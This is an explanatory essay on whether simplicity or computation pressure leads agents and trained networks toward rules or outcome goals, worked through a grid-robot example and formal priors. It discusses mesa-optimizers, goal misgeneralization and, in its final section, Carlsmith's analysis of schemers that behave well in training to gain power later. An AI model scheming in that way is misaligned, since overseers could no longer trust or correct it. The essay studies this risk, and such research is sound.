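# Short Description versus Cheap Execution: Whether Bounded Agents and Trained Networks Settle on Rules or Outcome Goals

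## What does it mean to call an outcome goal short and a rule fast?

An agent here means anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. An agent can choose an action by following a rule, which is an instruction that links a kind of situation directly to an action, such as "stop at a red light". It can also pursue an outcome goal, such as "be at the airport by six", which is a criterion that ranks states of the world without specifying what to do. A driver can stop at a red light without predicting anything, but getting to the airport by six requires the driver to think about traffic and parking, compare a couple of routes and pick one. Planning, or search, means generating options, predicting their results and comparing them at the moment of choice.

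The rough idea that outcome goals are short and rules are fast comes from cases like this one. The airport goal takes six words and covers every starting point and closed road, but the driver has to plan each trip afresh. A book that gave the next turn from every street corner in the city would run to hundreds of pages, but looking up a turn would take only a second.

"Short" refers to description length, the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) it takes to write something down in a fixed language. A knitting pattern with the line "repeat row 1 forty times" is shorter than the same pattern with all forty rows written out. "Fast" refers to running time, the number of computing steps a program takes to produce an output. Long multiplication on paper takes more steps than looking up the answer in a times table. Caching means storing the result of a computation to look up later instead of working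 it out again, as a child does by memorizing the times table.

Designers of AI systems mostly do not choose between rules and goals themselves. They train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, by changing the weights until the program does well on examples. Many different programs would do equally well, so the result depends on the training process's inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some of these programs rather than others. People have such biases too. Nearly everyone who is shown 2, 4, 6 continues with 8, although infinitely many other formulas fit.

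*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) hypothesizes that penalties on description length favour trained models that search for actions scoring well on an internally represented objective, while penalties on running time disfavour them. It calls such models mesa-optimizers. *Value systematization* (Richard Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent might come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. On both accounts, pressure towards simplicity can turn many separate instructions into one goal. The dispute is over whether pressure to save computation is strong enough to keep the instructions in place.

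### A robot on a grid

We can count both description length and computation in a small example. A robot moves on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, 1,024 in all. Walls fill some cells, one open cell is the exit, and the robot can step up, down, left or right.

The robot's designer could store a move for every cell in a table. Each entry is one of four moves and takes 2 bits, so the table takes 2,048 bits, including entries for wall cells, which the robot will never use. At each step, the robot does one lookup to find the move for its current cell, then makes that move.

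Or the designer could store the exit as a goal. A row number and a column number take 5 bits each, so the goal takes 10 bits. To act on the goal, the robot also needs a world model and a planning program. A world model is stored knowledge of how the world is arranged and how actions change it. Here it is a map that marks each cell as wall or open, at 1 bit a cell, together with the fact that a step into a wall fails. A standard planning program works outwards from the exit. It writes 0 on the exit cell, 1 on each open neighbour, 2 on their unmarked open neighbours, and so on until the numbers reach the robot's own cell. The robot then steps to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. In a bad case, the program marks nearly every open cell on the grid before the robot moves.

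The goal alone is 10 bits long, the goal with its map is 1,034 bits, and the planning program adds more. Arguments about whether goals are short often depend on which of these lengths a writer means.

If the designer fills in the table correctly and both robots break ties between equally good steps in the same way, the robots make the same move in every open cell. They then have the same policy, which is the full mapping from situations to actions that an agent follows, however the agent produces it.

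### Three distinctions that come apart

The table robot and the map robot differ in three ways, each of which can change without the others. The table robot has a rule, which gives instructions about moves, while the map robot has an outcome goal, which gives a criterion about places. The table robot looks up its answer, while the map robot searches for it at run time. The designer writes 2,048 bits of moves for the table robot and 10 bits of goal for the map robot.

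A stored answer can serve an outcome. The designer runs the marking program once to number the whole grid, writes down the downhill step for each cell, and then discards the numbers, the map and the goal, keeping only the move table. The table contains no reference to the exit, but every entry for an open cell was chosen because it leads there. Chess programmers have done the same on a very large scale. They build endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate through every position with up to seven pieces, and one version takes up 18.4 terabytes. A player who consults it plays these positions perfectly without looking ahead.

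A trained network can be in the same position. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point to the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even with the program's tree search switched off, so its moves are reactions to the board. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter and helps predict the next move, but it is an observer's summary. The network need not contain that sentence or anything that serves the same function.

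Moral philosophers have long drawn a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of views that judge acts by their results) separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. An investor may judge an investment by its total return and still do best by buying an index fund without calculating much. The essay *Act utilitarianism* supports the distinction with an everyday example, calling it implausible that anyone should consider the effect on everybody's wellbeing before buying each can of soup. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, but that this can be awkward for those who then deny rules any part in the criterion of rightness.

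Someone may therefore follow a rule because it serves a result or simply because it is the rule, and their conduct can look the same either way. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a filter that sorts a language model's private reasoning by the reason given for following its written constitution. One label is for reasoning that cites only the rule, and another is for reasoning that follows the rule because doing so serves an outcome, in this case the good of America.

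Following a rule can also require search. Suppose the grid robot must keep moving and "never enter a cell you have already visited". Checking whether one step obeys the instruction is easy, but a robot that checks only one step at a time can walk into a dead end where every remaining move breaks the rule. To obey for a whole trip, it has to look ahead and compare routes by how long they stay within the rule. No place on the grid is better than any other for this robot. Ngo gives a human example in religious scholars, who debate endlessly how each rule in the Bible or Torah applies to modern life. Their rules concern conduct, but working out what the rules require is slow.

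Rules and outcome goals also vary in length. The rule "When there is a wall in front, turn right" fits on one line. Hubinger and colleagues observe that simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a learner there gains nothing from search. Outcome goals can be long. If the grid robot's owner gives every cell its own score from 0 to 255, the scores take 8 bits each and 8,192 bits in total, four times the length of the move table. These scores rank states of the world, as an outcome goal must, and they have no short description unless they follow some pattern.

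A thermostat is an intermediate case, which Orseau and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so brevity gives an observer little reason to prefer either.

They also measured clearer cases on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered a triangle along various paths and compared how many bits two kinds of description needed to account for its moves. A "device" description specifies a reaction to each of the 24 combinations of the cell ahead and the last move. Under an "agent" description, the triangle mostly takes a best route to a particular balloon. When the triangle followed the walls, the device description needed about 29 bits and the agent description about 66 (converting the published figures to bits).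 When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the device description needed about 26 bits and the agent description about 16. So which description is shorter depends on the behaviour. The comparison also favoured the agent description, because the count left out the map and the work of finding the best routes, which a real robot could not get for free.

### Why it matters which one an agent has

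The table robot and the map robot behave identically as long as the grid doesn't change. If a new wall closes a corridor, the map robot changes one bit of its map and finds another route, while the table robot keeps stepping into the wall until someone rewrites its entries. If the exit moves, the designer changes at most 10 bits in the map robot and perhaps hundreds of entries in the table robot.

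This flexibility is useful only if the goal is the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so the agent may learn either goal. If it learns the second, it may navigate skilfully to red objects that are not doors in a maze where the doors are blue. A planner with the wrong goal remains competent in situations its designers never tested, whereas a stale table is more likely to produce plainly useless behaviour.

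Trained agents do fail in this competent way. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, though it missed less often than an agent that ignored coins would have. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that modest variety in training was enough to fix the problem. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

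Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as "move right", which is close to a rule, while Shah and colleagues describe it as a goal of reaching the end of the level, which is an outcome. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in an ordinary CoinRun level. They would predict different behaviour in a level whose only path doubled back to the left, where an agent that simply moves right would get stuck and one that plans a way to the end would turn round.

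Good behaviour in familiar cases is weak evidence for the same reason. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can pick up new rules, a model that had never seen the rule for a Minesweeper task passed on all three boards because it took the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to be what the rule required. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm inside it, not by its input and output. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

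More training of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in general that training in an environment that fits two goals equally well may leave an agent with the unintended one. Experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) support this, using some levels that distinguish a true goal from a stand-in and others that do not. Some agents did well where the two goals agreed but scored highly on the stand-in where they differed, although training had never rewarded it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames this as the problem of predicting what an agent will pursue in a new environment, given only how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

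## How do formal priors trade length against time?

When several programs fit the same evidence equally well, a learner can choose among them using a prior, which assigns each program a weight before any evidence comes in. Some priors depend only on a program's length, while others also depend on its running time. The second kind puts bits and steps on one scale, so we can work out how many bits shorter a slow planner must be to get the same weight as a faster program.

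### Length alone

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because very few such records have a program much shorter than themselves. Fortnow shows in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Most possible move tables for the grid robot therefore have no short description.

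Ray Solomonoff turned length into probability in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and each additional bit halves that chance. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, we compare the weights of its possible continuations.

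No computer can calculate M exactly, but in theory, predictions based on it converge on the right answer for every pattern a computer could generate. This guarantee comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds it unclear what a preference for short programs adds. The guarantee therefore gives little reason to expect real learners to settle on short goals.

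M also ignores running time. Fortnow remarks that a small program is of little use if we must wait the lifetime of the universe for its output.

### Adding the logarithm of the running time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both. The Levin complexity of a string is

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t over all programs p that print x

where t is the number of steps p takes. The logarithm is to base 2, so it counts doublings. One step costs nothing, 1,024 steps cost 10 bits and a million steps cost about 20. A program that runs a million times slower than its rival therefore makes up the difference if it is 20 bits shorter, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

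Kt adds little for running time even when a computation is too long to finish in practice. Suppose the grid robot planned by trying every sequence of 50 moves. With four options at each move, there are 4^50 sequences, or about 10^30. Kt adds only 100 bits for checking them all, though a computer that checked a billion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe.

Counting only the logarithm of running time makes sense if the aim is to measure how hard a program is to find. Fortnow describes a search procedure, also due to Levin, that runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a share of 2^(−|p|) of the total time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about t × 2^|p| steps of the whole search, whose logarithm is |p| + log t. Adding one bit to the program's length doubles the search time, and so does doubling its running time. Kt therefore measures how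 long a blind search takes to produce a string.

By contrast, the energy needed to run a program grows in proportion to the number of steps it computes. A battery-powered robot that computes twice as many steps uses twice as much energy, and it uses energy again to compute its next move. People who think computation keeps rules in place usually have this repeated energy use in mind, and a logarithm of the number of steps greatly understates it.

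*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies Levin's measure to neural networks that process images. If a short program can reproduce what a layer computes by reusing the same blocks, then |p| + log t for that program is an upper limit on the layer's complexity. This limit applies to finished networks and does not establish whether training favours networks that can be reproduced this way.

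### Two speed priors

A speed prior is a weighting that penalises running time as well as length. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced the first one. It rests on a procedure that works through numbered phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones. Each phase has a weight of 2^(−i), and within a phase each program that prints x contributes 2^(−|p|). The prior of x is the total:

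S(x) = the sum over phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over programs p that print x in phase i)

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a simpler variant that turns Levin's cost directly into a weight:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t over all programs p that print x

They also rewrite Schmidhuber's prior to compare the two. A program of length |p| that needs t steps first finishes in roughly phase |p| + log t, which has weight about 2^(−|p|) / t. Multiplying by the program's own 2^(−|p|) gives 2^(−2|p|) / t, and later phases only double the total. So, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t.

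Under both priors, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Adding one bit to its length halves the weight in the variant and quarters it in Schmidhuber's original Speed Prior. The original is therefore more favourable than the variant to short, slow programs.

Schmidhuber penalised time because he thought that whatever process generates our observations probably has limited resources too. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) postulates that the total weight of all strings that no method can compute within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant meets this condition, with a total of at most 1/t. Any program p that prints such a string takes more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−|p|) / t. The terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, because no program is the beginning of another and each one therefore corresponds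 to a separate share of the possible coin flips. Dividing by t gives the limit of 1/t.

All the strings that take more than a million steps to compute thus share at most a millionth of the weight. A factor of a million is the same 20 bits as before, which is small compared with the factor of 2^1000 that a program loses if it is 1,000 bits longer than its rival.

Filan and colleagues also prove that, as a sequence grows, programs whose running time eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the quickest program's contribute a vanishing share of the weight. This does not eliminate a planner that takes a fixed 4,096 steps for each move where a table takes one, because both running times grow in proportion to the number of moves and the planner's handicap stays at a factor of 4,096.

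In theory, the variant's mistakes grow only with the logarithm of a sequence's length if some program generates the sequence in polynomial time (meaning that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length). But the known method for computing the variant takes doubly exponential time, and the one for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time. Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can closely approximate either prior on every string, so a real learner could follow such a prior only roughly.

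### Harsher penalties

Eric Allender's measure adds the running time itself to the length, giving |p| + t. The program only has to produce any single symbol of the string on request, and t is the time it takes to do so. Printing the whole string would take at least a million steps for a string of a million symbols. This measure suits an agent, which needs one move at a time. More generally, we can add any fixed number of bits per step, and Allender's measure adds one.

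A prior can also use a hard cap, which ignores running time up to a limit and rules out every program that exceeds it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) does this in its analysis of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It considers only programs that finish within set limits on steps and memory. The drawback is that someone has to choose the cap. Filan and colleagues, whose own prior needs no such choice, make this point about an earlier predictor by Vovk, which fixes its limits in advance and can fail on sequences that need more time.

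Capping the running time does not make the shortest program easy to find either. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, discuss the problem of deciding whether a string has a program below a given length that finishes within a given time. No polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem if secure one-way functions exist. These functions, which much of cryptography depends on, are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

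Another way to count uses Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of gates that each combine a few bits into one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Goldberg and colleagues describe a small circuit as a compressed version of a long table, with a built-in way to look up any entry. Fortnow links circuit size to Allender's measure with a theorem that a family of yes-or-no questions has circuits of polynomial size exactly when its table of answers has a polynomially small |p| + t.

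Repeating one instruction a thousand times makes a program barely longer, but a circuit needs a thousand copies of the gates. Circuit size therefore grows with repeated work as well as with stored information, while depth grows only with work that must happen in sequence. Goldberg and colleagues note that circuits built from threshold gates, which fire when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, are a discrete analogue of neural networks.

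### Scoring the grid robot

We now score the two robots from the previous section, using assumed figures chosen to be plausible and easy to work with. The move table takes 2,048 bits and one step per move. The planner takes 510 bits (500 for the search program and 10 for the exit) and 4,096 steps per move, enough to check the four neighbours of each of the 1,024 cells. The map is already in the robot's memory, so for now we don't count it towards the planner's length. We also don't count the table's short lookup program. Strictly, Kt applies to printing a whole string, but here we apply it to a single move.

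| Penalty | Move table | Planner | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2,048 | 510 | Planner |
| Kt (length plus log of time) | 2,048 | 522 | Planner |
| Schmidhuber's prior (twice the length plus log of time) | 4,096 | 1,032 | Planner |
| Length plus 0.1 bits per step | 2,048 | 920 | Planner |
| Length plus 1 bit per step | 2,049 | 4,606 | Table |
| Length, with a cap of 100 steps | 2,048 | Excluded | Table |
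| Circuit size, in gates | About 3,100 | At least 4,096 | Table |
| Circuit depth, in gates | About 20 | Up to 4,096 | Table |

Under Kt, the planner's 4,096 steps add 12 bits, but its shorter description saves 1,538, so it leads by 1,526 bits. It would lose only if each move took more than 2^1538 steps, a number with 463 digits. Schmidhuber's prior counts the saving in length twice and still adds 12 bits for time, so the planner's lead grows to 3,064 bits.

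With a linear penalty, the result depends on how many bits are charged per step. The planner is 1,538 bits shorter than the table but takes 4,095 more steps, so the table scores better once the penalty exceeds 1,538 / 4,095, or about 0.38 bits per step. The theory doesn't set this penalty, which would have to come from the agent's circumstances, such as how much energy a step uses and how scarce memory is.

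A cap on steps either excludes a program or ignores how slow it is. A cap of 100 steps excludes the planner, however short its description, while a cap of 5,000 steps allows it with no penalty for slowness.

The circuit figures are rougher. A lookup circuit can select an entry with a tree of switches, each built from about three gates, which gives the totals in the table. For the planner, we allow one gate per step, although a real step would need several. The depth of 4,096 assumes that the steps run one at a time, and a circuit that marked many cells at once would be shallower.

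The comparison also depends on whether a penalty applies to each move or to a lifetime of moves. Suppose both robots make 1,000 moves and the planner searches afresh each time, taking about four million more steps in total than the table. Under Kt the gap in time is still 12 bits, because both totals have grown by the same factor, so the logarithm doesn't reflect the extra computation that builds up when an agent acts often. Under a linear penalty on total time, the penalty rate above which the table scores better falls from 0.38 bits per step to 0.00038.

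### Which machine does the counting?

Every score in the table depends on a reference machine, the computer or programming language in which we write the programs and count the steps. The invariance theorem limits this dependence for length. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine alters each Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. For any two fixed machines, that number becomes negligible as the strings get longer.

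Sterkenburg points out that this does not help with one particular string, because if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. The grid robot is such a case. In a language with a built-in planning instruction, the planner would shrink from 510 bits to little more than the 10 bits of its goal. If the language instead had a one-bit name for this exact move table, the table would shrink to one bit and score better than the planner under every penalty above.

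The second language is obviously contrived, but Sterkenburg argues that the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine to another, and that arguments for requiring a natural one look like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so saying that a learner prefers simple programs tells us little until we know which language they are simple in.

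Time depends on the machine too. Schmidhuber recommends machines with several work tapes (strips of memory that the machine reads and writes one cell at a time), because a machine with only one can be quadratically slower. Squaring the planner's 4,096 steps gives nearly 17 million, but Kt rises only from 522 to 534. If the table still takes one step, the penalty per step at which it wins under a linear penalty falls from 0.38 bits to about 0.00009, and a cap of 5,000 steps now excludes the planner it used to admit. The logarithm is thus the safest choice for results that should hold on many machines, but finding out what a particular brain or chip has time to compute requires counting its actual steps.

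Counting a lookup in the table as one step assumes that the robot can jump straight to any entry in memory. If it had to read its memory along a tape, it might pass nearly 2,048 bits before reaching the right entry.

### Identical behaviour, different programs

The priors M, S and S_Kt weight each string by adding up the contributions of all the programs that print it. This makes them hard to use for comparing planners with tables. The table robot and the map robot make the same moves from the same starting cells, so writing down their moves gives the same string. A prior over strings gives that string one weight, so it cannot favour either robot.

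The string's weight can be divided among the programs that produce it. If we treat the scores above as though they were for the whole string, the planner contributes 2^(−522) to S_Kt and the table contributes 2^(−2048), so far more of the weight comes from the planner. But a learner that selects high-weight behaviour could still produce it with a table. A short planning program makes the behaviour likely, but doesn't indicate which program the learner ends up running.

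To compare the robots themselves, we need a prior over programs. If each program p has weight 2^(−|p|) / t, an observer who knows only the robot's moves should consider the planner 2^1526 times as likely as the table. Arguments that simplicity favours agents with goals need such a prior because they concern what is inside the agent.

Orseau and colleagues met a related problem with their "device" and "agent" descriptions. In their general theory, a device can be any program that turns inputs into outputs, including an interpreter that takes a goal and plans how to reach it. They observe that, under a Solomonoff prior, describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than the length of the interpreter, which for the grid robot is the 500-bit search program. They add that a speed prior greatly weakens this limit, because the interpreter also takes time to run. But for a planner as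 fast as the grid robot's, a logarithmic penalty on running time adds only 12 bits.

If a prior penalizes devices for running time but does not penalize agents for planning time, almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by squaring the weight of each goal, from 2^(−length) to 2^(−2 × length). This correction is rough because a goal's length does not measure how long it takes to plan for. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

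The two robots have different policies if a policy specifies a move for every cell in every possible maze, because they respond differently to a new wall. A prior over behaviours can then favour one policy over the other. Observations from a single unchanging grid fit both policies equally well, so an observer who has seen only that grid must rely on the prior to choose between them.

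## When is an outcome goal really shorter than the rules it replaces?

The grid robot's planner came to only 510 bits because we left out its map. An agent that acts on an outcome goal needs the goal, a search procedure and a world model. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments* describes a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger that adds the lengths of these three parts. Hubinger was comparing trained models that all had the same world model and search procedure, so only their goals differed in length. In a comparison with rules, the lengths of the search procedure and world model also count, because an agent with rules may need neither.

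The map takes 1,024 bits. If the designer has to write it into the robot, the planner's total rises to 1,534 bits, and it is only 514 bits shorter than the 2,048-bit move table, down from 1,538. Which one is shorter now depends on the size of the grid. The table takes 2 bits per cell and the map takes 1, so the planner is shorter only if the grid has enough cells for the saving of 1 bit per cell to exceed the length of its search program. On a 16-by-16 grid, the table takes 512 bits and the planner takes 764. On very large grids the planner is much shorter, but it is always more than half as long as the table, because the map alone is half as long.

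The planner's size advantage grows much faster when the robot has several possible exits. Each new exit adds 10 bits to the planner, but the rule-following robot needs another 2,048-bit table. With 100 exits, the planner takes 2,524 bits and the tables take 204,800.

These tables repeat a lot of information because the same walls shape all of them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that even a policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model of the world, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. The theorem covers agents that take a goal as input and can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, with a limited failure rate compared with the best possible agent. When such an agent is given goals of the form "do this or that", its choices show which option is more likely to succeed,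 and enough of these choices make it possible to estimate how each action changes the environment. For an action that has a particular result half the time, the paper's formula puts the estimate within 0.1 of the true probability if the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 steps, and within 0.01 if it is optimal for goals with up to 5,001 steps.

So a set of rules that covers enough goals also contains the world model, in a bulkier form. But the theorem concerns only the information the rules contain, and doesn't imply that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that care only about the very next state. Nobody can extract a world model from such an agent's choices, so it may not need to store one.

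Without walls, the map shrinks to a few bits that mark the grid as empty, but the planner still needs its 500-bit search program. Two lines of rules would also lead to the exit: "If the exit is in another row, step towards that row. Otherwise, step towards its column." If these lines take 100 bits, plus 10 for the exit's position, they are much shorter than the planner. They also require no prediction. Because they work for any exit, adding destinations no longer helps the planner.

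| Grid | Move tables | Planner | Two-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls, map not counted, one exit | 2,048 | 510 | Gets stuck |
| Walls, map counted, one exit | 2,048 | 1,534 | Gets stuck |
| Walls, map counted, 100 exits | 204,800 | 2,524 | Gets stuck |
| No walls, one exit | 2,048 | About 510 | About 110 |
| No walls, 100 exits | 204,800 | About 1,500 | About 1,100 |

### Mazes and tic-tac-toe

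Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to argue that a preference for short programs could produce a planner even if the training examples have no variety. The program is given a maze and must output a path from start to finish. If training uses a single long, complicated maze, a program could store every turn, but that list would be long, whereas a general path-finding program is fairly short. A training process that selected strongly for short programs might therefore find one that solves all mazes, even though it was trained on only one maze.

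This argument assumes that the program receives the maze as input, so the map doesn't add to the program's length. Even then, the grid robot's 510-bit planner is shorter than a list of moves for one trip only if the path has more than 255 moves, because the list takes 2 bits per move and includes nothing about cells off the route. If the program also had to store the map, the path would need more than 767 moves. No shortest route on a 32-by-32 grid is that long, because a shortest route never uses all four cells of a two-by-two block and so visits at most 768 of the 1,024 cells. For a single trip on this grid, a planner that has to store the map is therefore never shorter than the list.

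Hubinger and colleagues expect the most compression in tasks whose details vary widely but whose overall structure stays the same. Chess, shogi and Go have far too many positions to list, but one strategy, a tree search guided by rules of thumb, works well across all of them. A classifier trained on random noise, by contrast, probably can't be compressed at all.

Their counterexample is tic-tac-toe, which can be played with only a few rules, beginning with "complete a line if you can" and "otherwise block your opponent's line". But this doesn't show that the rules are shorter than a planner. The game is so simple that a program that searches every continuation is also short, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. The rules have a clearer advantage in speed.

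### Is a reward function the shortest description of a task?

A well-known claim that goals are short comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, using a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action. A reward function that scores only states is an outcome goal in numerical form. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to recover the reward function from optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes their view that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, more so than the policy.

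Two papers give some theoretical support for "succinct". *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that decision problems commonly have simple dynamics and a simple reward but a much more complex optimal Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect after each action. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs an extreme case from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition on a list. Very shallow circuits can represent the resulting problem's dynamics and reward, but finding the best action is NP-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time.

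Both papers measure complexity by the circuits a function needs. If we count only description length, the gap largely disappears. A short program can try every option and pick the best, so the shortest program for an optimal policy is never much longer than the reward, the dynamics and a planning program combined. An optimal policy is much longer than that only if the agent has to store it as a table or compute it quickly.

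The reward is also usually a small part of the total description. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reward is typically much easier to learn than the dynamics. The grid robot's reward is succinct if we compare its 10 bits with the table's 2,048, but that comparison leaves out the 1,524 bits for the map and search program.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks in some environments can't be expressed with the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action. A possible example is the instruction "never enter a cell you have already visited", because a score attached to a cell is the same on the first visit and the second. The paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and, if so, find one.

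Other rewards aren't short. The Gradient points out that a designer who hand-wrote a reward for driving would have to include stopping at red lights, staying off the sidewalk, avoiding pedestrians and so on, and give each a weight. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to learn the weights from human drivers, which saves the designer work, but the reward still includes the weights.

Ng and Russell's method also favours short rewards by design. The same behaviour can be optimal for many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, so they add a penalty that pushes most states' rewards to zero. So a short reward from this method is only weak evidence that the original agent had a short goal.

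The word "transferable" also has problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned under one set of dynamics may lead to the wrong behaviour under another, even if the two are almost the same. Suppose an observer concludes that the grid robot earns a point whenever it makes the move in its table. This reward predicts every move correctly until a new wall blocks one of them. After that, the reward still favours that move, even though it now means walking into the wall.

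### One policy, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use rewards like this one to argue that a preference for short descriptions can't identify an agent's goals. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which here means anything that turns a reward function into a policy, however badly. The grid robot's moves fit at least four such splits:

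- The robot wants to reach the exit and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the exit and always chooses the worst plan for doing so.
- It wants nothing and follows its table regardless.
- It wants only to make the moves in its table, and makes whichever move scores best at that moment.

The second description is the first with two minus signs added, so it's only slightly longer. The third and fourth need little more than the shortest program that produces the moves. No planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be much shorter than that program, because together they also produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to Kt and to length plus running time, though the fourth description then needs an extra assumption.

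They also conjecture that the split a person would find reasonable takes longer to describe than the empty ones, because a reasonable account of someone's goals has to specify when and how they are irrational. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details, and people from different cultures would disagree about which count as mistakes.

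This part of their argument is less convincing. A reasonable account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. If human brains combine something like values with something like planning, the shortest program for human behaviour may contain both. The empty descriptions would then be slightly longer than the reasonable account, since they are built on top of that program. But the description with two minus signs would still be only a few bits longer, even though it attributes the opposite goals to the same person.

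So even if "it wants to reach the exit" is part of the shortest account of the robot's moves, we can't conclude that the robot contains that goal. Orseau and colleagues could infer which balloon their triangle was heading for because they had already assumed that an agent mostly takes a best route and that it has one of only four goals.

Looking inside an agent can help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and have estimated her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident play that he will. She calls either way, but a program that models the first motive does a different calculation from one that models the second. Someone reading the program could tell which motive it models, provided that the parts labelled "cards" and "behaviour" really stand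 for those things.

### What a goal costs inside a network

In a neural network, "short" can mean at least two things. Carlsmith's "re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is how few of the network's parameters, mainly weights, the algorithm takes up. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, partly because it doesn't depend on a choice of programming language. It also has a clearer link to training, since an algorithm that takes up fewer parameters leaves more for other work.

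The two measures can give different results for planners. A Python program can repeat a search step with a short loop, but a network whose layers don't share weights needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition, as a circuit does.

Carlsmith asks whether a preference for simplicity would lead training to produce schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so schemers could have very simple goals. To see how much capacity a simpler goal might save, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a concept such as honesty takes up. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for at least 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million parameters. Using a much simpler concept in the goal would then save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

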